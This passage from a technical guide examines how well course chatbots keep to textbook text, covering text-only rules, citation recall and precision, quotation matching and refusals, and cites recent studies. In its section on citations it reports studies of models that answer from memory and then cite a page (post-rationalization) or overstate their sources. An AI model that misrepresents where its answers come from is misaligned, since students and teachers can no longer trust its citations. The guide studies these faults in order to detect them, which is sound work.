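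| "Reference content from this textbook section" (Levonian and colleagues) | The model must use the passage | The model must still bring the passage in, and may add its own knowledge | Allowed |
| "ONLY use information provided" (Jayaweera and colleagues) | The model must use the passage | The model must not answer | Forbidden, if it takes the rule literally |

Only the last wording is a text-only rule. The third requires the model to use the text but doesn't forbid it from using anything else. It may also do harm when the search finds the wrong page, because the model then has to work irrelevant material into its answer.

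How the rule names the source also matters. "Answer only from the textbook" is looser than "answer only from the passages below", because a model may have been trained on a well-known textbook or an older edition of it. It could then repeat a sentence from the old edition and still appear to comply.

### Why an instruction can't remove the model's own knowledge

A rule in the system prompt is part of the model's context, so it can only change how likely each next word is. Developers train their models to follow instructions, so the words "only from the passages" make the model more likely to choose words that fit the passages. They don't change the numbers that encode the model's own knowledge, and every word of the reply still depends on those numbers.

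An instruction to answer only from the text is more likely to fail at least once in a long answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the instruction cuts the chance of the model adding a detail of its own from 30 per cent to 3 per cent at each point where it could add one. A reply with one such point will keep to the text 97 per cent of the time. If a reply has 20 such points and they are independent, the chance of at least one outside detail is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent.

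The model also needs some of its own knowledge to read the page. Page 212 doesn't explain what credit is, or that a firm has to pay its debts on time, and a model without this knowledge couldn't connect the page with a student's question. Under the rule, the model should use its knowledge to read the page but not to add claims, though the line between the two isn't sharp.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier experiments on the inner workings of models, which found that some components mainly bring in text from the context and others mainly bring in remembered facts. Errors arise when the first kind fail to retain information from the passage, or when remembered facts overwrite what the model took from it. An instruction can shift the balance between these components, but it doesn't remove either kind.

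*Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 27 middle-school teachers write their own rules for chatbots, using a choice of six models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots' behaviour matched the teachers' rules in 70.4 per cent of cases and their stated purpose in 59.3 per cent. The teachers tested the chatbots themselves, without students. Their rules mostly concerned teaching style and limits on behaviour, so the figures apply to instructions in general, not to the text-only rule.

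Developers shouldn't assume that stronger wording will make a model more likely to answer only from the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave two small open models the same questions with instructions of three strengths. Mistral-7B averaged 45.7 per cent correct with "Try to answer based on", 46.5 with "based only on" and 49.5 with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". OLMo2-7B dropped from 45.2 per cent with the weakest wording to 30.8 with the strongest. These averages include tasks in which the models were supposed to use their own knowledge. On text-only questions where a plausible passage contradicted Mistral's own answer, Mistral scored 57.8 per cent with the weakest wording and 53.9 with the strongest. Larger and newer models may respond differently.

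Repeating a rule sometimes makes a model more likely to follow it. Stilerman, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively*, built a tutor for premodern Japanese at Stanford and wanted it to ask one question at a time. Models often ignored a simple version of this rule, especially the smaller and cheaper ones. The version they kept states the rule, gives an example of a breach and states the rule again. They also report, without figures, that their untidy, repetitive prompt worked better than trimmed versions. After a limited number of questions a day, their university's subscription moved students to a smaller model, which was much less reliable. A developer should therefore test a text-only rule on every model that students might reach.

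### When the text agrees with the model, and when it is silent

If the claim that cash earns a low return is both on page 212 and in the model's own knowledge, the model will give the same answer whichever it draws on. A teacher who tests a chatbot with ordinary questions about an ordinary textbook will therefore see good answers with or without the instruction to answer only from the text.

The instruction is harder to follow when the text is silent on a point, because the model may have something to add and nothing in the text contradicts it. In Wright's test with machine-learning course material, most of the ungrounded answers came from a model that had received relevant passages and filled in details they lacked. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), which tested small models on searches of journalists' document collections, suggests that this is more likely with some subjects than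 others. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, often referred to documents and facts it hadn't found in its search when the subject was AI and the environment. It did so far less on a collection of specialised legal and business documents. An index of the severity of its hallucinations, here meaning unsupported statements, was 22.5 for the first collection and 1.5 for the second.

The study suggests that familiarity may explain this, since the model had probably seen much more about AI and the environment in training. If that is right, introductory courses are the riskiest, because so much has been written about their subjects. A model can add far more from its training about cash management than about a lecturer's unpublished case study.

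Much of what models add is interpretation rather than invented facts. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of them then checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

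Hallucinations appeared in 40 per cent of ChatGPT's ten responses, 40 per cent of Gemini's 15 and 13 per cent of NotebookLM's 15. Most were overconfident readings of the documents. For example, the tools described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. The few worse errors included fabricated quotations and a claim by ChatGPT, not found in the document it cited, that a ban would respond to Chinese policy.

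Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its retrieval and citations. Retrieval alone can't explain the difference, since ChatGPT also used it, and the three tools ran on different models, which may have affected the results. The gap between Gemini and NotebookLM is only four responses out of 15. The experiment used the summer 2025 versions of the tools, and none of its five questions included an instruction to answer only from the text. It tested a journalist's task, not teaching, so its percentages don't predict how often a course chatbot will fail.

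These kinds of error could still easily occur with a textbook. From page 212 a chatbot might write that "the authors advise cautious firms to hold more cash", although the page contains no advice. If a history textbook reports one scholar's view of what caused a war, the chatbot might state that view as fact. Such sentences contain no strange names or numbers to alert a student, so a teacher checking answers should look closely at the words that connect and describe the facts.

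### When the text contradicts the model

Contradictions matter most to a lecturer who uses their own definition or method. Experiments on these contradictions have given conflicting results, partly because the experiments differed in their details.

To find each model's existing answers, Sun and colleagues asked it in several phrasings whether each possible answer to a question was right. They kept only the questions on which the model always accepted one answer and rejected the others. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model consistently answered that fishing was the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai, the passage might describe residents who work in medicine, engineering and trade. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passage, explain its answer and choose among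 four options. The test used general questions and involved no students or course material.

An instruction to answer only from the text didn't stop GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen2.5-14B from relying on what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's own answer than when the passage agreed with it. Qwen2.5-14B scored 87 per cent with passages that agreed, 70 per cent with plausible contradictions and 42 per cent with implausible ones.

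Jeripity Venkata found almost complete obedience. He took 100 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and gave five models a single false sentence with each. When the prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document", all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the results varied widely:

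| Model | Share of answers that followed the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

Jeripity Venkata's models read one blunt sentence and gave a short answer, whereas Sun and colleagues used longer passages, required an explanation, and included the model's preferred answer among the options. Any of these differences may have led the model to rely more on its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues' largest drops also came from passages they had deliberately made hard to believe. A textbook's special definition is more like a plausible contradiction, so a model will probably follow it in most cases, especially if the page states it plainly.

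The rule itself may have little effect on whether a model follows the text. In a larger run with 450 questions, Jeripity Venkata gave the models the false sentence with no instruction, and Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still followed it in 97.6 to 99.1 per cent of cases. A chatbot that gives the textbook's answer instead of the usual one is therefore only weak evidence that its text-only rule works, since it might have done so without the rule. A question that the text doesn't answer is a harder test of the rule.

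The models followed the false sentence less often if they had already answered from their own knowledge earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4 to 84.0 per cent, and to 71.0 per cent for the best-known facts. This could happen in a course if the search finds the relevant page only after the student's second question. The chatbot may then stick to its first answer even if the textbook contradicts it.

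A teacher can reduce the risk when writing the notes. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's score on plausible contradictions rose from 70 to 86 per cent. Repeating the passage also helped the models they tested. A lecturer whose definition of liquidity differs from the usual one might therefore follow it with "this differs from the definition in most textbooks, because…". If this sentence is in the same passage as the definition, the search will return both.

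In the test closest to a classroom, *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025) systematically altered textbooks to contradict the model's own knowledge, then compared ways of searching them. A version of GraphRAG was the most accurate, but ordinary search by meaning was a good low-cost choice for general use. A developer can run a small version of this test by changing a few facts in a copy of the course text and checking whether the answers change with them.

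### When the supplied text is wrong

A model that follows the text over what it learned in training will also repeat the text's mistakes, such as a misprint, an outdated tax rate or a garbled formula.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often false passages lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right. The study tested two older models on 100 general questions about common misconceptions, and involved no students or course material. GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly without any passages. When given three false passages with each question, it got 42 of those 74 wrong. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, got a similar share of its originally correct answers wrong.

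The false statements caused only part of this loss. With three Wikipedia passages meant to support the right answer, GPT-4o still got 28 of the 74 wrong, probably because an automatic search had picked the passages and some were incomplete or irrelevant. One false passage among the three raised the number to 31, and two raised it to 34, even though the prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages disagreed.

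GPT-4o's wrong answers also sounded more certain when the supplied passage was false. On a scale from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite, they scored 1.6 points higher on average than its wrong answers with accurate passages. These scores rest on the author's own judgement of the wording. If a textbook contained an error, the chatbot would repeat it to a student confidently and cite a page that confirmed it.

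Experiments suggest that telling the model to speak up when the text looks wrong would work for some facts and not for others. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. It scored 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7 per cent when the passage plausibly contradicted it. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all the false sentences. The tests differed in their questions as well as their models. Sun and colleagues chose questions with more than one acceptable answer, whereas a question about a film's director usually has only one. A model may therefore notice a wrong date but accept a doubtful claim about economics.

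Such a rule could also lead the chatbot to question every departure from common usage, which would undermine the lecturer's own definition that the text-only rule was supposed to protect. It seems better to look for errors before students arrive. The developer can give a model each page, warn it that the page may contain errors, and ask it to list statements that conflict with its own knowledge. The teacher then decides which of these are mistakes and corrects the stored text. A person has to decide because GPT-5.5 answered only 62 per cent of Jeripity Venkata's 450 questions correctly without a document, so many of its objections to obscure facts would be wrong.

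### Three strengths of instruction in a mathematics test

In 2023, Levonian and colleagues tested whether people like answers that keep close to the text. They were helping to develop Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda use through WhatsApp. They randomly sampled 554 posts from the discussion board of an American mathematics platform and kept 51 questions about facts and concepts, such as "what is monomial". Most of the posts they dropped asked for help with a procedure.

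For each question, their program found one section of an open prealgebra textbook, and GPT-3.5 wrote three answers. With no guidance, the model received no textbook section and acted as an encouraging tutor for a 13-year-old in Ghana. With low guidance, it received the section and a note that the section "may be helpful" if relevant. With high guidance, it received the section and an instruction to use its content. The paper's main text gives this instruction as "Reference content from this textbook section in your response", but the appendix gives it as "Use examples and language from the section below to format your response".

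Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers from best to worst without knowing which was which, with three or four of them judging the answers to each question. They also marked whether the textbook section contained none, part or all of each answer.

The raters preferred the low-guidance answers to both of the others. The high-guidance answers were the most grounded, but the raters liked them no better than the answers written without the textbook. The low-guidance answers weren't noticeably more grounded than those written without the textbook, so groundedness can't explain why the raters preferred them. The raters also often disagreed about whether an answer was grounded.

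The search may have made the high-guidance answers worse. Three of the researchers judged that about 71 per cent of the retrieved sections were on topic, but that only a third contained even a partial answer to the question. An instruction to use the section will therefore often have made the model draw on text that didn't help. But the researchers looked for a link between a section's relevance and the raters' preferences and found none, so this explanation remains a guess.

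The study does not support a conclusion against strict grounding, though later writers sometimes cite it as evidence for one. It never tested a text-only rule, since even the high-guidance wording left the model free to add its own knowledge. It also did not measure learning or have pupils rate the answers. The model it used, GPT-3.5, is several generations old, and a current model would probably blend a textbook section into its reply more smoothly.

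No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with a current model or with students as raters. The KAIST course provides some indirect evidence from students. Even with the permissive wording "may refer to", some regular users found the chatbot's answers too confined to the course material and short of wider explanation. Kweon and colleagues suggest changing the system prompt to encourage fuller answers. But one of the Madrid students welcomed an assistant that kept to the class's notes.

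### Additions that the text does not contain

The complaint at KAIST points to a serious objection to the text-only rule. Teachers usually go beyond the book. They compare a firm's cash to a household's savings, make up a firm with a debt of 80,000 euros, or explain what credit means to a student who has missed a lesson. Page 212 contains none of this. A model that follows "ONLY use information provided" literally can do little more than rephrase two sentences, which won't help a student who has read them without understanding them.

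One option is to let the model add explanations from outside the text, provided it labels them. The student gets the explanation and can see which parts come from the course. Labels also make the rule easier to check, because a teacher only has to trace the unlabelled sentences. Any of these that the cited passage doesn't support is an error.

How much the model should be allowed to add to the text depends on the subject. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for tutoring, and found factual errors in five. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. This suggests that a model's own examples are unlikely to be wrong in school mathematics. The Stanford tutor for premodern Japanese was less dependable. It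 switched between two readings of a verb ending in a poem and presented each with the same confidence, although the ending has puzzled experts too. Sample instructions for such a tutor tell it to acknowledge ambiguity, which is another sign that a rule alone may not be enough.

For the finance textbook, the rule might read like this:

> 1. Take every claim about finance from the passages below, and cite the page.
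> 2. To explain a claim you have cited, you may add an analogy, an example with invented numbers, or the meaning of an everyday term.
> 3. Put each addition in its own paragraph, without a citation, and begin it with "Not from the textbook:". If its numbers are invented, say so.
> 4. Never use an addition to answer a question the passages don't answer, or to give advice they don't give.
> 5. Leave out any addition that would conflict with the passages.

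A student who asks "What does holding cash help with?" could then get this reply:

> Holding cash helps a firm meet its debts when credit is scarce (p. 212).
>
> This example is not from the textbook, and its numbers are invented. A firm has to repay 80,000 euros this month, and no bank will lend to it. It can pay if it holds 100,000 euros in cash, but with only 20,000 euros it is 60,000 euros short.

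Without the fourth instruction, the model could reply to "How much cash should a firm hold?" with "Not from the textbook: about three months of expenses". The label would be accurate, but the teacher wanted the chatbot to refuse questions that the course text doesn't answer. The invented example carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since a student might mistake 100,000 euros for a recommended amount. Giving two amounts with different outcomes makes that less likely.

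The weak point of this scheme is that the model writes the labels, and it can't reliably distinguish what came from the passage from what didn't. It will therefore sometimes present outside knowledge as the textbook's. Hagar and colleagues' results suggest that this is most likely in sentences that interpret the text. The model will probably leave a sentence such as "the textbook clearly favours caution" unlabelled, because it reads like a summary of the page. A developer who checks a sample of replies should start with these unlabelled interpretations. The labelled paragraphs also need to be checked for truth, using a source other than the textbook.

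## Requiring citations and quotations

Labels tell the student which paragraphs the chatbot added to the textbook. For everything else in the answer, the student needs a citation that leads back to the book. The developer can ask the model for a page reference, a numbered passage after each statement, or an exact quotation that software matches against the text. With a stricter format, the program can check more before the student sees the answer:

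| Format | What software can confirm | What the student still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Page reference | The page exists and the program linked it to the topic | Whether anything on the page supports the answer |
| Numbered passage after each statement | The model had that passage in its context | Whether the passage supports that statement |
| Exact quotation | The quoted words occur in the passage | Whether those words support the whole statement |

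None of these formats proves that the model took a statement from the place it cites.

### Page references from a textbook's index

*Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) describes an assistant for an undergraduate thermodynamics course at the University of Delaware. Stan takes its page references from the textbook's index. A program extracted about 1,500 index entries with their page numbers, along with the chapter and section titles. When a student asks a question, the program searches these entries and selects five, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, writes a reply from them.

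For the request "Explain fugacity", simple code picks out the word "fugacity" (a quantity that engineers use in place of pressure for real gases and liquids), and the language model suggests related terms such as "chemical potential". The program scores each index entry against both sets of terms and keeps the higher score. An earlier version used a weighted average, which could lower the score of "fugacity coefficient" from 21 to 6.3 and drop the entry if the language model did not suggest the term. The model receives five entries in the form "Liquid(s), fugacity of, pages 316–317", with the section title added. It then writes a short explanation and lists the pages.

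All the page numbers in the reply are real, because the model copied them from the entries. But the explanation defines fugacity as a component's tendency "to escape from a system", and the model received only index entries and titles, none of which contains a definition. The definition must have come from its training, although the system prompt restricted it to the context. The model also referred the student to an equation in section 7.4 without having been given the text of that section. Furst and Venkateshwaran consider such additions unlikely but possible, though there is one in their own example.

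A page reference of this kind shows that the book discusses the topic there, which is enough if the student only wants to know what to read. When the language model is unavailable, Stan gives just the topic and its pages, so it doesn't offer anything it can't provide. The method runs on an ordinary laptop and doesn't need to search the full text. Copyright may protect a published index, so Furst and Venkateshwaran recommend asking the publisher's permission or having the instructor write a list of topics. They haven't yet evaluated whether Stan helps students learn.

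A page reference is stronger if the model has read the page, but one page can contain dozens of statements. Lawyers face the same difficulty with court opinions. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks legal citations. The model must check whether the cited page supports the specific claim, and must not accept a citation merely because the case is about the right topic. In the invented finance textbook, page 340 is about cash dividends, so it would seem a plausible source for almost any statement about cash.

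### Scoring numbered passages

If the model cites a numbered passage after each statement, the student knows what to compare with what. A teacher can also score the citations, using two measures:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

Suppose passage 1 is page 212 of the finance textbook, passage 2 is page 340, and the chatbot gives this answer:

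> Holding cash helps a firm meet its debts when credit is scarce (passage 1). Cash earns a low return (passage 1, passage 2). Most firms hold enough cash for three months of expenses (passage 1).

Page 212 fully supports the first two statements but not the third, so citation recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Of the answer's four citations, the two to passage 1 for the first and second statements support them. Passage 2 adds nothing to the second statement, and passage 1 doesn't support the third, so citation precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent.

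A developer needs both scores because a model can raise either one without giving a better answer. If the model removed the citation from the third statement, precision would rise to 67 per cent, but the statement would still be unsupported. If it cited every passage after every statement, recall could rise, but the student would have to search through every passage. The developer should leave paragraphs labelled "Not from the textbook" out of the count, since under the system prompt the model should not cite anything for them.

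High scores don't guarantee a good answer. The single sentence "Cash earns a low return (passage 1)" gets 100 per cent on both measures, even as a reply to a student who asked about the benefits of cash. The scores also depend on a judgement of what counts as support, made by a teacher, a judge model or an automatic entailment check.

The size of the numbered passages affects the scores too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that numbering every sentence makes the citations worse, although a student can check one sentence faster than a paragraph. They divided long documents into numbered pieces of one to 32 sentences and gave four open models 585 questions, always with the whole document in the context. A judge model scored citation precision and recall for each statement, with half a point of recall for partial support, and the researchers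 combined the two into one score. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, since a model that cites more text is more likely to include the evidence.

Pieces of one or two sentences gave the lowest scores, and pieces of four to eight sentences usually gave the highest. When Llama 70B cited eight to 15 sentences for a statement, it scored 0.372 with single-sentence pieces and 0.667 with eight-sentence pieces. Across the models and amounts of text, the best size scored a median of 40 per cent higher than the smallest. Piece size made little difference to the accuracy of the answers themselves.

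Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting a text into sentences separates words that depend on each other. If the second sentence on page 212 read "It earns a low return", a student given a citation to that sentence alone wouldn't know what "it" is. They tested older models than a school would choose today, on general documents and without students, so the best passage size for a course text may differ. Numbering paragraphs is a sensible start, and the interface can highlight the relevant sentence within each one.

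A working citation does not prove that a reply is supported by its source. In Shapiro and Lindemann's audit of ten requests to CourseChat, every citation led to a real passage, so a test for broken citations would have found no problems. However, the AI agent that reviewed the replies found only three fully supported. Four failed because the search missed evidence in the course materials, two contradicted their sources, and one was partly grounded. The sample was small and chosen for diagnosis.

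### Matching quotations against the text

To get an exact quotation, the developer tells the model to copy the supporting words and give the passage number. Ordinary code then looks for those words in that passage. It should not search the whole book, or a quotation from page 340 could pass with a citation to page 212.

The strictest match requires the same characters in the same order. It catches invented quotations, but it also rejects genuine ones that differ only in a line break or the shape of a quotation mark. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores capitalization, extra spaces and different kinds of dash if the exact match fails. Developers should be careful about copying this for subjects with formulas, where *P* and *p* may mean different things.

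Models also leave words out when quoting. *GRACE* (2026) describes a set of legal questions built from Canadian statutes, for which the model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. These quotations were valid, but a simple search would have treated them as fabricated because the words weren't adjacent in the statute. The program accepted them if every piece occurred word for word. Zhang and colleagues similarly allowed an ellipsis if the pieces around it occurred in the source in the same order.

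Allowing ellipses can change a quotation's meaning. "A firm that holds more cash can meet its debts … when credit is scarce" consists of two exact pieces of page 212 and would pass. But omitting "more easily" turns a claim that the firm can meet its debts more easily into a claim that it can meet them. A quotation that stops before "when credit is scarce" passes even the strictest match, although it drops the condition. To reduce these risks, a developer can forbid ellipses and have the program show the student the full sentence around each quotation.

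Approximate matching is riskier. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, accepts a quotation if its matching score exceeds 0.6. The score starts from the ratio 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. Suppose a chatbot misquotes page 212 as "Cash earns a high return". Four of the five words match the real sentence, so the ratio is 2 × 4 ÷ 10, or 0.8. OpenNovelty adjusts the ratio before applying its limit. A chatbot that accepted any unadjusted ratio above 0.6 would show students this misquotation, which says the opposite of the book.

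Whatever the rule, the program compares the quotation with the stored text, not the printed page. If text extraction has garbled a formula, the program will accept an exact copy of the garbled version and reject a quotation in which the model has silently corrected it.

### Exact quotations that prove too little

Current models are good at copying text. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 of them 222 questions that a language model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. No students took part. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences. After each claim, it added the section's name and a short quotation in a marker that an interface could display as a clickable number. A program checked the quotations, and a judge model decided whether they supported every point in the sentence.

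The table shows seven of the models. The figures for the revised instruction come from a second test, described below. For the last column, a language model searched the same sections for evidence the quotations left out.

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported, with revised instruction | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence (original instruction) |
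|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 produced 1,065 quotations, and all of them matched the source. But they fully supported only 37.1 per cent of its claims, mostly because the claims contained details that the quotations lacked. In one answer, it recommended discussing low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks, with a pregnant patient. The quotation included the dose and purpose but not the 12-week start.

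The last column suggests that Opus 5 usually took the missing details from the guidelines but quoted too little. That is a milder fault than making them up, but a student who sees only the quotation can't tell the difference. Opus 5 did worse on long sentences. Among its claims with a matching quotation, the quotation fully supported 59.3 per cent of claims under 25 words and 28.1 per cent of claims with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so long sentences explain only part of the gap between the models.

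Changing the system prompt's wording from "a SHORT verbatim passage" to one that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" raised full support by about 17 percentage points for Opus 5 and 13 for GPT-5.4. The quotations became about a quarter longer. GPT-4.1-mini got worse, which is another reason to test a prompt on the model that students will use.

The weakest models often failed to follow the format. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so readers couldn't tell which claim each one supported. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added a closing summary without a citation. A program can easily detect both faults.

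These percentages depend on the judge model. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, but another judge model graded most of the models considerably more strictly. The differences between strong and weak models are therefore more reliable than the exact figures. Every question had an answer in the guidelines, which made the task easier than a course chatbot's.

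Some claims went further than their quotations, for example by turning "should" into "must". The judge found this fault, which Zhang and colleagues call strength inflation, in 40 of the 645 claims that Opus 5 supported with a matching quotation. It was much rarer than missing detail but can do more harm, because an overstatement contradicts the page, while a missing detail may well be on it.

CourseChat's candidate model made the same mistake when it turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. Nine of its answers to the twelve stored cases, including this materially wrong one, passed the program's checks of format, sources and quotations.

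The program withheld the other three answers and showed a fixed message instead. In two cases, the passages lacked the evidence. The third was a follow-up question that the model could have answered, so a student would have received a needless refusal. The twelve cases are a small sample chosen for diagnosis, and the candidate differed from the existing tutor in model, prompt and format at once. An independent comparison found the candidate better than the existing tutor in five cases, equal in three, mixed in one and worse in three. Shapiro and Lindemann didn't put the candidate into service.

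For the finance textbook, the rule might read like this:

> 1. Make one claim per sentence, in fewer than 25 words.
> 2. After each claim from the textbook, give the passage number and copy the words that support it, without leaving any out.
> 3. The quotation must support every point in the claim, including how certain it is and under what conditions it holds.
> 4. If no quotation supports a point, delete that point.

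The developer must also decide what happens when a quotation doesn't match the supplied text. Withholding the whole answer is the safest response when the model has invented the quotation, but a poor one when the only error is a misplaced comma. A program could return the draft to the model once for correction, then remove any claim whose quotation still doesn't match and show the student the passage itself.

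### Answers first, citations afterwards

A language model writes from left to right, so a citation at the end of a sentence can't have influenced the words before it. The model may have chosen its source in advance, for instance in the hidden reasoning that many models write before they reply. Or it may have answered from what it learned in training and then looked for a passage to cite, which is called post-rationalization.

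Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment in 2024 to detect this. They used Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from retrieved passages and cite them. The questions were real ones that Wikipedia answers. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage.
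3. The model answered again, and the researchers counted how often it cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A bare phrase states no fact, so a model that relied on the content of the passages would have no reason to cite it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was a random one, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalization is common.

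The experiment didn't include unaltered passages for comparison, so the model might have cited some of the passages even without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan, whose model moved its citation for Heath Ledger to a Batman episode, repeated the test with this control in September 2026. They subtracted the share of citations that occurred without the added phrase from the share that occurred with it.

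The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited 100 per cent of these passages without the added words, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the added words, it cited 79 to 90 per cent, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations for the statement in question, the added words did have an effect. The 55 per cent from 2024 is hard to interpret without such a control.

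In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan altered retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited for the statement. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of statements on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. The figure was 9.1 per cent on a third Wikipedia set and 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages, so the rate depends heavily on the material.

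They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. This training produced no detectable gain in citation faithfulness. Two agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on the web pages. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. The lack of a large improvement isn't surprising, since the reward didn't depend on the citations. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows the added words.

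In some of these cases, the model may just be following the rule to answer from the passages, because the passage it cites does contain words from the answer once the researchers have added them. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and didn't check the cases by hand. They also tested only one small model and models derived from it, and they always added the words at the end of the passage. Their figure of one in seven therefore can't be taken as an estimate for a course chatbot that runs on a current model.

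In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside a model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence without one.

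Whether the model cited depended heavily on matching names. Early in the computation, the model marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurred in the document. Copying the signal at that one word from one run to the other could switch the citation on or off, even though the question was identical in both runs. The signals where the model wrote the answer weren't among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

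They didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this suggests. Their irrelevant documents also differed from the relevant ones in both names and facts. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a better test of whether the name alone triggers a citation. If it does, a small model might cite page 340 for a claim about cash just because both contain the word "cash".

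### When the page supports the answer anyway

An unfaithful citation does little harm if the student opens the page and finds the support there. A lecturer who writes a handout from memory and looks up the page numbers afterwards cites in much the same way, and nobody thinks the handout is worse for it.

Researchers who consider it harmful mainly worry about trust. Wallat and colleagues argue that a reader takes a citation as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and may trust the model more than it deserves. Van Dort and Heuss add that the risk is greatest for people who can't judge the source themselves, and cite earlier work in which even misleading explanations made people trust a system more. Many students are in that position with a difficult text. A beginner may find the right words on the page but miss a condition attached to them.

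But in that case the page doesn't fully support the statement, and a better check of citation support would reveal the problem. The same is true when a lecturer defines a term in an unusual way. If the model gives the usual definition from memory and cites the page with the lecturer's version, the citation is unfaithful, but it also fails to support the answer. A teacher can catch this without knowing how the model works internally, as long as the test questions cover points where the course differs from other textbooks.

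Even when a citation fully supports an answer, a model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching page may leave out something important on that page. It could answer "Is holding cash a good idea?" with only the benefit and correctly cite page 212, though the next sentence on that page gives the drawback. Citation recall and precision would both be perfect. For a student, this omission is probably a more serious fault than finding the source after the answer.

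Asking the model to quote before it answers, as CourseChat's candidate model had to, might help with both problems. The quoted words are then in the context when the model writes its explanation, and can influence what it writes. Shapiro and Lindemann didn't test the order separately, and the false guarantee about cash shows that quoting first doesn't prevent every error. A developer can try both orders on the course's own questions and check whether the answers include the conditions and drawbacks that the cited pages give.

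## Refusing questions the text does not answer

Requiring the chatbot to quote the textbook helps only when a passage contains the answer. When no passage does, the chatbot should refuse. A missed refusal occurs when the chatbot answers a question it should have refused, and a false refusal occurs when it refuses a question the textbook answers. Most ways of reducing one error increase the other, so a developer has to measure both.

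### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six reasons why a text may not answer a question. The table applies them to the invented finance textbook. In these examples, the book also gives the return on cash for two firms, and a revision slide disagrees with page 212.

| Type | A student's question | The difficulty | A good reply |
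|---|---|---|---|
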